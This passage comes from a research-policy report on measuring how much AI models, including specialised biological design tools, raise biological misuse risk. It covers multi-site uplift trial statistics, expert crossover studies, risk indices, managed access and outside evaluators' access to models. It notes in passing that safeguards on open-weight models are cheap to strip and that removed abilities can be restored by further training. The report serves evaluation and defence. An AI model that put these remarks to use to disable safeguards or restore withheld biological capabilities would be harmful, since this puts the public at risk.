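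Sites also need the same rules for recruitment. Even if they all used Active Site's limit of two weeks' previous laboratory experience, one site might attract engineering students and another people who had never studied science. The protocol should therefore require a common test of prior knowledge. It should also set how participants are paid, because a bonus for success makes people try harder but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

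Training in using AI should also be the same at every site. If each site designed its own course, the results would partly reflect the quality of the teaching. Active Site's course used general exercises unrelated to the study tasks. The protocol also has to list which websites and tools the comparison group may use. Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and let participants read online forums but not post questions.

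The model version needs the same control. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), a multicentre evaluation of a tool that matches patients to medical trials, the researchers fixed the code, prompt, model and settings in advance for most of their tests. They advise hospitals to treat any substantial change as a new version and test it again before using it with patients. An uplift trial could apply the same rule and start a new comparison whenever the developer replaces the model.

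Scoring should be blind and, where possible, central. At Active Site, two couriers who knew which group each person was in collected the samples and shuffled them before other staff measured them. In a joint trial, one laboratory could score samples from every site. If transporting samples there is impractical, the organisers could send identical reference samples to all sites to check that their instruments give matching results.

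Stopping rules set when researchers may look at the results and what would end the trial early. If researchers test for a difference at the 5% level each time another fifth of the data comes in, and stop as soon as they find one, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. A protocol can allow early looks by setting a much stricter threshold for them. The protocol should also name who can halt work at one site or all of them after an accident or security breach.

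Pre-registration means publicly recording the main outcome and the planned analysis before the results are known. It makes later changes visible but does not prevent them. On the second day of its trial, Active Site relaxed the liquid-measurement standard that participants had to meet before moving on to other tasks, because few had met it. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success by four-fifths, to match what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. These changes were reasonable, but if 16 sites each made their own, they would no longer be running the same trial. A single committee that does not know the results should approve any change and apply it at every site.

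### Combining sites and tasks

The simplest way to combine the sites is to add up all the successes. This works for the overall average if individuals are randomised in the same proportions everywhere, but it does not show how far the effect varies. Analysing each site alone has the opposite problem, because 20 people per group are too few to give a useful estimate. A hierarchical model, the kind that Hong and colleagues used to pool their five tasks, is a compromise that can cover sites as well. For person i at site s doing task t, it might take the form:

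log-odds of success = aₜ + bₛ + cᵢ + (θ + uₜ + vₛ) × AI

The terms aₜ, bₛ and cᵢ account for how easy the task is, how well the site is run and how able the person is. The variable AI is 1 if the person has the AI tool and 0 otherwise. The average effect of AI is θ, and uₜ and vₛ are how much more or less it helps with a particular task or at a particular site.

The model moves each site's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the site has little data. Suppose the average risk ratio is 1.4 and a small site reports 3. Suppose also that, on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for ratios, the true effects vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.3, and this site's estimate has a standard error of 0.6. The site's own result then gets a weight of 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 20%, and the model's estimate for the site is about 1.6. If the site had enough participants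 to reduce the standard error to 0.2, the weight would be 69% and the estimate about 2.4.

Real differences between sites also limit how much precision a trial can gain by recruiting more participants. With four sites and the same variation, the average risk ratio would remain uncertain by about 34% in either direction even if each site recruited an unlimited number of people. With 16 sites, this would fall to about 16%. A joint programme should therefore prefer many medium-sized sites to a few large ones, as long as it can supervise them. Three or four sites are also too few to estimate well how much sites vary in general, so the result would depend heavily on the analysts' assumptions.

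Pooling results across tasks needs more caution than pooling them across sites, because participants at different sites attempt the same tasks. Hong and colleagues fitted four versions of their model after the Active Site trial. The versions gave broadly similar estimates of the overall effect but different estimates for individual tasks. If a joint protocol specified the model and the tasks in advance, nobody could choose a version because they liked its result.

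### Nine difficulties that researchers report

Paskov and colleagues asked their 16 interviewees what makes uplift studies hard and what might help. They grouped the answers into nine challenges and nine solutions, which all appear below.

| Challenge | What can go wrong | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The tasks are unrealistic or cover only some routes to the goal | Shared libraries of tasks |
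| Comparison groups | Studies differ over what people without AI may use | Agreed baselines and sets of permitted tools |
| Recruitment | Attackers cannot take part, and specialists are costly | Staggered product releases as natural experiments; AI agents as stand-ins in pilot runs |
| Skill with AI | Participants differ, and the public keeps improving | Measuring skill, training people and balancing the groups |
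| Changing models | The AI changes during the study | Fixed, clearly labelled versions |
| Spillover and secret use | The comparison group benefits from AI | Monitoring, separation, blocked websites and amnesties |
| Expectations | People know whether they have AI and behave differently | Statistical analysis after the trial |
| Documentation | Secrecy hides how researchers did the study | Advisory boards and tiered access to details |
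| Interpretation | Readers apply a result to other models, people or years | Most of the remedies above |

The list comes from experience, and nobody has tested most of the remedies in uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and 16 agreed to take part. Fourteen of the 16 worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. Six of the 16 studies discussed were about biology.

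Paskov and colleagues consider only one of the nine challenges to be specific to language models: the AI can change during a study without anyone telling the researchers. This risk grows with the length of the trial. Running a trial at several sites adds another problem, because a company may update the model in one region before another. Randomising people within each site would keep the local comparisons fair, but the sites would be testing different versions of the model. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the whole study, through a secure research service if necessary. As a check, every site could ask the model the same harmless questions each morning and look for a sudden change in its answers or refusals.

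A more familiar problem is that people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, much as patients in a drug trial may get the drug elsewhere, except that AI is much easier to get. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. But if a fifth of the comparison group in the planned trial secretly used AI and benefited fully, the group's success rate would rise from 6.6% to 7.9%, and the trial would need about 530 people per group instead of 318.

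Interviewees suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which people could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay, so that researchers could exclude their data. But people who are struggling may be the most likely to cheat, and removing them would leave the comparison group unusually able. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their original group for the main analysis and using the information about cheating in a secondary one. This is safer because it preserves the benefit of randomisation and still shows how much cheating might have affected the results.

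Differences in skill with AI are harder to handle because it is unclear what skill level a trial should represent. The interviewee from an AI company thought a complete novice might gain little from a chatbot but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to get the most out of their models. At Active Site, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that previous experience with AI changed its effect on cell culture, but their trial was too small to rule this out.

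Sites can measure participants' skill with AI before the trial and divide experienced users evenly between the groups. This makes the comparison fair but does not show what more skilled users could achieve. One interviewee complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use the same model in a few years. To measure the later risk, a joint trial could add a group with several weeks of AI training. That would require another 318 participants and delay the result, so it makes most sense for an open-weight model, which will remain available while people learn.

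Information security affects both the trial and what readers can learn from it. The researchers did not expect to publish 3 of the 16 studies. Even published accounts can omit basic facts. One interviewee asked of the documents that companies release with their models, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Such details would rarely help an attacker. For more sensitive details, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed advisory boards and different levels of disclosure for different readers. Active Site had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. A joint programme could keep funders off its board if it wanted the decision to be visibly independent.

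### Description or statistical tests

A shared protocol with 636 participants makes sense only if the average effect is worth measuring. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer observation to hypothesis tests because people vary so much, the outcomes are hard to measure, and regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They think researchers should record each part of the task in detail, including people's mistakes and how they respond to the AI's advice, and give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

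Variation between people is a weaker objection than it appears. Randomisation balances aptitude and motivation across trial arms on average, and the sample-size formula for a success-or-failure outcome already allows for these differences. Variation does make an average less informative about any one person, which is a reason to report results for subgroups, though this takes more participants.

Their claim about decisions is also doubtful, because a rule that takes effect when a model doubles beginners' success needs a yes-or-no answer. Observers at Los Alamos could see that a chatbot had described a red button that didn't exist, but they couldn't tell how many people would have failed without that mistake.

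Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the size of a descriptive study. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers might see AI help that leads to success about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people, close to the number needed for the powered trial. The rule also treats one attempt each by 100 people as equivalent to 100 attempts by one person, although a persistent person learns from failure. If one person did succeed, researchers would need a comparison group to judge whether the AI had made the difference.

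The Active Site trial shows weaknesses in the case for powered, pre-registered trials. It had a registered outcome, a power calculation and a public analysis plan, but the calculation was based on success rates that turned out to be far too high. As a result, the registered outcome was less informative than the records of individual steps, which the researchers analysed later. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also depended on notebooks and conversations, which researchers would not have kept if they had recorded only success and failure.

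A very strict threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. The guidelines recommend 0.5% because researchers in a new field have many ways to find false effects, and early mistakes can set bad precedents. But in a trial with 318 people per group, that threshold would reduce the chance of detecting a real doubling from 80% to 50%. When the question is whether a model makes an attack easier, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications, and they advise reporting the size and uncertainty of an effect instead of simply calling it significant or not. The framework has not yet gone through a pilot or systematic review by the field.

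Much of the disagreement disappears once the trial is large enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues expected uplift studies to remain too small for useful statistics. That is true of most single laboratories, but 16 laboratories together could run a large enough trial. They also propose large, rigorous trials, possibly run by a consortium, to find out where AI helps. The guidelines call for researchers to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews. A joint protocol should register one main outcome for the decision about risk and plan these observations just as carefully. Small descriptive studies are most useful before the trial, when they can reveal that a task is too easy or that the assumed success rate is wrong.

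### Keeping pace with new models

Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the Active Site trial and the publication of its results. Using several sites at once saves time, since the trial's laboratory alone would need more than four eight-week rounds to handle 636 people. But each round still takes eight weeks, and recruitment, ethical review and analysis take months more. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that even a new user interface might change how much people benefit from an AI tool.

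Organisers could do much of the preparation before a new model arrives. A shared library could hold tasks with known success rates, tested scoring methods and ethical approval at every site. The programme could also maintain a standing cohort, a list of screened beginners willing to take part at short notice. Practice would affect a second attempt, so each person could do a given task only once, and the cohort would need constant new recruits. Researchers would have to measure members' skill with AI again at the start of each trial, since they would keep using chatbots while they waited.

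Medicine has a similar arrangement called the platform trial. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how researchers test several treatments under one master protocol with a shared comparison group, adding or dropping treatments while the trial continues. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, is a well-known example. In an AI trial with this design, two new models could share one comparison group, so researchers would need three groups of 318 instead of the four needed for separate trials.

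Researchers should compare each model mainly with people who took part at the same time, because people and the internet change, even though reusing the comparison group from an earlier year would save more. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that platform trials raise further problems, including how to define the effect and how to allow for many comparisons. For example, if a programme tested five harmless models separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%.

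*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes another saving, for trials of models that predict a patient's risk of disease. When an old and a new model give the same prediction for a patient, researchers may be able to reuse that patient's result from the earlier trial. This would rarely work for a whole conversation with a chatbot, because one different reply can lead the user to ask different questions, but it might work for a single choice, such as which DNA components a model recommends.

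Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest turning the results of large trials into tests that need no participants. Researchers would find the points at which AI helped or misled people, recreate them with text, images, sound and video, and give them to each new model. These tests could show within days whether a model still gave the bad advice that had stopped earlier users. They would not show how people would respond to better advice, or what new questions they would ask a more capable assistant. The programme would still need occasional trials with people, using some of the same laboratory tasks, to check whether models that do better on the tests also help beginners more. It should keep some of the tests private, since both participants and models could otherwise learn the answers in advance.

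## Specialised biological AI tools and expert users

Methods for evaluating chatbots work poorly for biological AI models. A specialist can grade a chatbot's advice, but often cannot tell from a new protein's sequence whether the protein would work. Most people who run biological models also have scientific training, so a trial with beginners leaves much of what the models can do untested.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models would mainly lower the barriers to misuse, while biological design tools would extend what sophisticated people could do. He thought the two together could increase the worst damage a biological agent could cause, which he called the ceiling of harm, and put such agents within reach of many more people. To find out whether a model raises this ceiling, evaluators have to compare what skilled people achieve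 with the model to what they achieve with the best alternative.

Safeguard evaluations have little to measure because most of these models have no safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* describes a pilot test in which RFdiffusion, a protein design model, refused none of the benign, ambiguous or malicious specifications it was given. For many such models, the only control is managed access, which limits who can use them.

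Only a laboratory test can show whether a design works. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that developers are still improving their models' ability to predict which proteins will function as intended. A working protein is also still far from a weapon. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism and giving it hazardous properties as separate achievements. Researchers have produced 16 viable AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, but as of September 2026 Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had validated a new AI-designed human pathogen in a laboratory. Such a study would itself create the danger, so evaluators have to rely on indirect methods.

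### The Global Risk Index

The least demanding method is to score tools on what is known about them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND did this in their Global Risk Index of September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains the method, which she helped develop. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, the prediction of pathogen properties and the automation of experiments. It found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones for detailed assessment. It then rated their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score. (Chan and colleagues give the total number of tools as 1,107.)

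RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", indicating high concern. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Across all 57 tools, the index found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility, so developers were generally not placing tighter restrictions on the more worrying tools.

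The index suits its purpose of identifying tools for deeper assessment, but it does not measure how much a tool helps anyone. A single score can also hide why a tool is concerning. A powerful tool that only a few researchers can use might score the same as a moderately capable one that anyone can download, although the first needs tight security and the second needs better defences elsewhere. If the first tool's developer published it, its score should rise sharply even though its capability had not changed.

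Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed in detail. This avoids giving attackers a list of tools to misuse, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the ratings by assessing the same tools themselves.

The ratings also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing a continuously updated successor. A language model will help screen technical descriptions before experts review them. RAND will publish summaries and share more with trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, but does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

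### Whether language models can operate the tools

A language model that can install a biological AI model, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs could let many more people use a specialist's tool. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of language models, did not cover their use of biological tools because no standard benchmark existed.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), tests AI models on redesigning a viral protein on a computer. Its designers have withheld the name of the virus and the property they chose. One of the nine tasks asks for an overall plan, and the others cover steps such as finding the protein's structure, choosing a design tool, running it and picking the best designs. Each task supplies the correct results of any earlier steps it depends on, so a model that fails at one step can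 still attempt the next.

Cai and colleagues gave 15 language models each task ten times. Seven models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task, so the results do not show what those models could do. The researchers also recruited 11 experts to do three of the tasks without AI assistants. The table compares the experts' average scores, out of 1, with those of the two strongest models.

| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
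|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Generating new designs with a tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The models' lead in planning is less impressive than it looks. The experts had only an hour, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' plans, including its own. The scores in the table also measure only whether a plan included the main steps, and the models did much worse on the technical details needed to carry it out.

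Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score on each of the eight practical steps at least once. It did so every time on four steps, but only 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on the other four. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the rates to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole sequence, which gives Gemini 3 Pro about 3%. If a user could recognise wrong answers and let the model try each step up to three times, that chance would rise to about 35%, assuming the attempts were independent. A model that seems unreliable on its own could therefore be very useful to an expert who can spot its mistakes.

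Low scores could also reflect poor elicitation. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 averaged only 0.29 at generating designs because it stopped early in seven of its ten attempts. In the other three it averaged 0.97, higher than the experts scored. Better supporting software might have fixed much of this problem.

ABLE does not test some of the hardest practical work, because its designers had already installed the tools. Nobody made the proteins, so a perfect score does not mean that a design would work. Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, which is plausible, but they did not measure this because nobody in their study worked with a model. They propose repeating the tasks with people of different skill levels, with and without language models.

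RAND tested newer models in June 2026. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven of them to choose a suitable tool from a list of 53. Six scored above 80% when the question only described a function. All seven did worse when it described a design goal with some potential for harm, partly because some models refused to answer. The two sets of questions also differed in content, so the drop does not prove that the context made the models worse at choosing tools.

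The researchers then had the models operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priority. Models that agreed to try could often complete the basic operations. When the task was to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, many failures came from a single mistake. Lee and colleagues think a careful person checking the work could have prevented many of these failures, but they did not test this. Adding biological information to the prompt, to imitate a more knowledgeable user, did not reliably improve the results. Expertise may therefore help more in checking a model's work than in writing its instructions.

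### Harmless stand-ins and conventional methods

Evaluators can find out whether a tool's designs work by using a harmless protein instead of a dangerous one. For example, they might ask the tool to redesign an enzyme to survive heat, then make the designs and measure how many still work.

One such study followed up a computer-based finding that AI could rewrite proteins of concern in forms that DNA suppliers' screening software might miss. Suppliers have since reduced this weakness, but its severity was unclear because nobody had tested whether the rewritten proteins would still function. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues addressed this in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. Lee and colleagues cite the work as evidence that AI tools still have limited ability to produce proteins that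 both escape screening and function, so a computer test alone would have overstated the danger.

The result applies to dangerous proteins only if they are about as hard to redesign as the harmless ones. Design models learn from existing data, so they may do better on well-studied proteins than on obscure ones. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues gave agents the same design task for a harmless fluorescent protein and an influenza protein, the agents' reliability depended on the protein. The stand-ins should therefore include both well-studied and little-known proteins, and evaluators should report the results for each group separately.

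The comparison also needs a baseline, because biologists improved proteins long before AI by making and testing many variants or by using older design software. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for studies of biological tools to report their marginal risk. It also suggested training a model only on data from before a certain date and testing it on problems that go beyond those data, which helps to separate prediction from memory. Developers already compare their tools with older ones to show progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo reportedly designed proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than proteins from earlier methods.

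For expert users, evaluators should compare an AI tool with the best conventional method, because experts would otherwise use that method. The tool's benefit depends on how many designs a user can test. Suppose 2% of designs from the conventional method work, compared with 20% from the AI tool. If one working design is enough, a well-funded laboratory that can test 100 designs gains little, because its chance of at least one success rises from 87% to almost 100%. Someone who can test only five gains much more, because the chance rises from 10% to 67%. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate per design and estimate its effect for different testing budgets.

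### Why there is little evidence on experts

Mueller and Donoughe write that evaluators need to measure uplift for the most skilled specialists, or "super-experts", and call this the hardest of the difficult cases. Suitable specialists are scarce, their time is expensive, and they differ greatly from one another. Of the 11 experts who attempted ABLE, the seven with hands-on experience of biological AI models had an average score of 0.94 for generating designs, while the other four averaged 0.72. With so few people, the estimate of this gap is imprecise, but it shows how researchers running a trial could mistake a difference in experience for an effect of AI.

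There is also no agreed scale for success. An expert who already scores 0.94 out of 1 can hardly score higher, however useful the AI is, so the scale needs to leave experts room to improve. The two obvious measures, the quality of the result and the time saved, may lead to different conclusions. A tool that saves a month without improving the final protein has a large effect on time but none on quality.

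Even with an agreed scale, ratios could mislead. Chan and colleagues expect state programmes to gain proportionally less from AI than less skilled users, but they argue that even a modest gain could matter more because these programmes have specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

Developers already have to judge how much their models could help experts. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known kinds of biological weapon, but did not cross the company's higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. Without a shared scale, another evaluator could look at the same evidence and place that threshold elsewhere.

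### A feasible study of experts

A crossover design suits a small group because each expert works both with and without the AI tool. Differences in skill then largely cancel out. The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between an expert's results on the two problems. Compared with a trial that splits people into two groups, a crossover needs this share of the participants:

share = (1 − ρ) / 2

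If the tool improves results by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, a trial with two separate groups needs about 126 experts for 80% power at the 5% level. If ρ is 0.6, a crossover needs about a fifth as many, or 28 once researchers allow for the uncertainty in small samples. A study of that size would be difficult to organise but possible, especially if several countries took part.

Each expert could receive two harmless protein design problems of similar difficulty, with two weeks for each. Researchers would randomise which problem came first and which one the expert solved with the AI tool. The expert would use the best conventional software for the other. The expert would submit 20 designs for each problem, and a laboratory that did not know which method had produced them would make and test all 1,120. The main outcome would be the improvement in each expert's best design, and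 the researchers would also record working hours and the share of designs that functioned.

The main weakness is that people remember what they learn. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first treatment to leave the body, but an expert who has learned a design idea from the AI tool will still have it when working without the tool. If experts who start with the tool keep half its benefit in the second round, the study would underestimate the effect by a quarter. Having everyone work without the tool first would avoid this, but researchers could not then separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice.

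Matching the problems is also difficult. If experts' individual backgrounds make one problem much easier for them than another, the correlation ρ falls and the study needs more people, about 50 at a correlation of 0.2. Researchers could test the problems on other specialists first, but that would use up some of the few available.

Experts' prior experience can also bias the result in either direction. Those new to a tool may be slow with it, which makes it look less useful than it would be after months of practice. Those who use AI every day may struggle without it, which makes the tool look more useful. Researchers should therefore recruit people experienced in working both with and without the tool, though this shrinks an already small pool. A two-week problem also cannot show whether AI would change a weapons programme that lasted years.

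### When the combination exceeds its parts

Even a good study of one tool may not show what happens when a language model operates several. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on this combination, drawing on experts from its member companies and elsewhere. Like Sandbrink three years earlier, it distinguished lowering the barriers to misuse from raising the ceiling of harm. Language models acting as agents could lower barriers by choosing tools, translating their outputs and coordinating the steps of a project. They could raise the ceiling by helping skilled people find designs that manual research would miss, or combine tools in ways that would otherwise be impractical. The brief describes preliminary concerns and contains no new measurements.

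Besides using existing tools, an AI agent might build a substitute for a restricted one from published papers, or restore an ability that a developer deliberately left out. Chan and colleagues describe a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training. Evaluators therefore need to test both what a biological AI model can do at release and what an agent could turn it into.

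To find out whether a combination exceeds its parts, evaluators need four conditions: neither kind of AI, each kind alone, and both together. In this invented example, trained biologists attempt a harmless design problem:

| | Without a language model | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional design software | 10% succeed | 12% succeed |
| Biological AI model | 15% succeed | 40% succeed |

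Separate tests would show that the agent adds 2 percentage points and the biological model adds 5. If the effects were additive, 17% would succeed with both. The actual figure is 40%, so combining them adds another 23 points that neither test would detect. Separate tests could miss even more of the effect for beginners. If beginners cannot run the biological model by themselves and the language model cannot design proteins without it, each tool could show no effect alone and still be dangerous with the other.

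Evaluators cannot test every combination of agent and tool. Ten agents and the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index make 570 pairs, and combinations of three would add many more. Evaluators could start with the 13 Red tools, give each agent access to all of them and record which ones it chooses. They could run these tests without human participants and reserve the scarce experts for combinations that do unusually well. They should record the configuration of both models and the software connecting them.

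The Forum also wants evaluators to examine whole sequences of actions, since each request an agent sends to a tool may look harmless on its own. This requires logs from both the language model and the biological tools, which often belong to different organisations. A language-model developer can download an open biological model and test the two together, but it needs the owner's cooperation to test a restricted one.

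## Access to models, data and restricted tests

Evaluators need permission to use restricted biological models and other material that would help to measure uplift. Developers, DNA suppliers, trial teams and intelligence services all hold such material, and most of them have at least one good reason to refuse access.

| Material | Usual holder | Question it helps to answer | Why the holder may refuse |
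|---|---|---|---|
| Model version without safety filters | Developer | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Someone could steal or misuse it |
| Frozen snapshot of a model | Developer | Did the AI change during the trial, and can others repeat the work? | Cost of running an old model; risk of theft |
| Configuration details | Developer | Which system did the evaluators test? | Trade secrets; details of filters could help people evade them |
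| Computing budget | Developer or government | How well does the model do with more attempts and better tools? | Cost |
| Trial transcripts and notebooks | Trial team | Why did participants succeed or fail? | Participants' privacy; hazardous content |
| Usage and misuse records | Developer | What do people try to do with the model? | Customers' privacy; liability for missed warnings |
| DNA synthesis orders | DNA suppliers | Do people try to turn designs into physical material? | Customers' privacy and trade secrets |
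| Threat intelligence | Intelligence services | Does a test task resemble a step at which attackers struggle? | Classification; protection of sources |

Evaluators need versions of models without filters, as a test of commercial products shows. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that most refusals of their biology tasks came from the provider's filters, which can block a request before the model has reasoned about it. With GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The researchers also asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable, without doing it, but the filters blocked so many of these requests that few judgements were left to study.

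Evaluators can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says her team found this cheap and fairly trivial for the models it tested. An attacker could do the same, so a test that leaves the refusals in place doesn't reliably show how people could misuse such a model.

Usage records show what people try to do outside a trial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times. These companies can therefore see what approved users do with their access. Releasing the records could expose scientists' unpublished work, and a company may also fear liability if its records show that it missed a warning.

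DNA orders matter because synthesis turns a digital design into a physical molecule, as Chan and colleagues observe. A supplier sees the sequence but cannot easily tell what the designer intended. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a tamper-evident record that would follow a design between tools and on to the supplier. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are that no organisation exists to run the shared system, the work would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions could review the records. Someone with harmful aims could also use an open tool that keeps no log, so the records would mostly cover legitimate users.

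### How much of a model outsiders can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole model and train it further.

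Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a virology question. With black-box access, evaluators might have to repeat the question many times to learn whether the model was close to choosing the right answer. With grey-box access, they could see this in a single run from the model's output probabilities. With white-box access, they could also train the model on similar problems to see whether a hidden ability appears.

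Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a large jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a model whose release depends on the result. They believe these levels match the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

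Outside evaluators often have limited time and access. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI safety institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access to give and often allow only black-box queries. The paper also notes that some companies, including Google DeepMind, do not usually name their outside evaluators, which makes it hard for readers to judge the evaluators' independence.

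A laboratory trial needs only black-box access because its participants just type questions and read answers, but the model should have no filters and stay the same throughout. Such trials also take a long time. Active Site's lasted eight weeks, whereas the longest category that Charnock and colleagues describe starts at just over 20 working days.

Evaluators also need to know that they are testing the right model. The main arrangements differ in how far they allow this:

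| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers from the released product, with filters on | How the product treats ordinary users |
| Vetted access | Answers from an unreleased or unfiltered version, sometimes with internal data | What that version can do, though not whether it is the version the developer says it is |
| On-site work | Documents, code or the model itself, under supervision | Whether the developer's records support its claims |
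| Tests run by the developer for the evaluator | The results that the developer sends back | Very little, unless the developer supplies a proof or lets someone observe |
| Secure computing environment | Results with a signed record of the model and test software | That a specific model took a specific test |

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Researchers have shown that a model's word probabilities can reveal its size and structure, and a malicious evaluator could misuse an unfiltered version. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of every file an evaluator opens, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms; however, all of these take staff time, which companies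 may not have.

If a developer runs the tests itself, it keeps control of the model but sees the evaluator's questions. A trusted execution environment can protect both the model and the questions by running the test in an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software and model it has loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that outsiders can use this statement to check that a specific model took a safety test under specific conditions and that nobody altered the results. Both sides must still trust the hardware's manufacturer. Charnock and colleagues write that such systems require all parties to be online at the same time and must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

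### Managed access to biological AI models

Developers of specialised biological models face a similar choice between publishing a model and keeping control of it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, January 2026) sorts these models into four risk levels. A model that predicts whether proteins interact would be at level 1, and one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data would be at level 4.

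Anyone could download a level 1 model. To download a level 2 model, users would have to show who they are and that they belong to a legitimate institution or group. At level 3 they would also need a reason to use the model, and at level 4 they would need a specific project that requires it. An application programming interface (API) lets people use a model without downloading it, so the owner can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. API access would require only the checks for a download one level lower.

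At level 2, the owner could check little more than an institutional email address. Level 3 might require an identity document or video call, plus evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the owner would also check the applicant's project plans, perhaps through funding documents or one of their colleagues. DNA suppliers make similar checks, but they go further when an order matches a pathogen or toxin.

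Evaluators can measure the quality of a model's designs through an API. An API may not be enough to find out whether someone with the full model could restore an ability that the developer had removed, because evaluators have to train the model further to test that. Some APIs allow further training without revealing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Owners could also let evaluators use the weights on a protected computer that prevents copying.

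Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. That would be unfair and could also distort measurement. If only researchers at leading Western universities can get access, evaluators will learn how much a model helps those researchers but little about how much it helps skilled people elsewhere.

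### Proving a score without revealing the model

A developer that refuses to share its model could still prove the model's score on a test with a zero-knowledge proof. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, in this case the model's weights.

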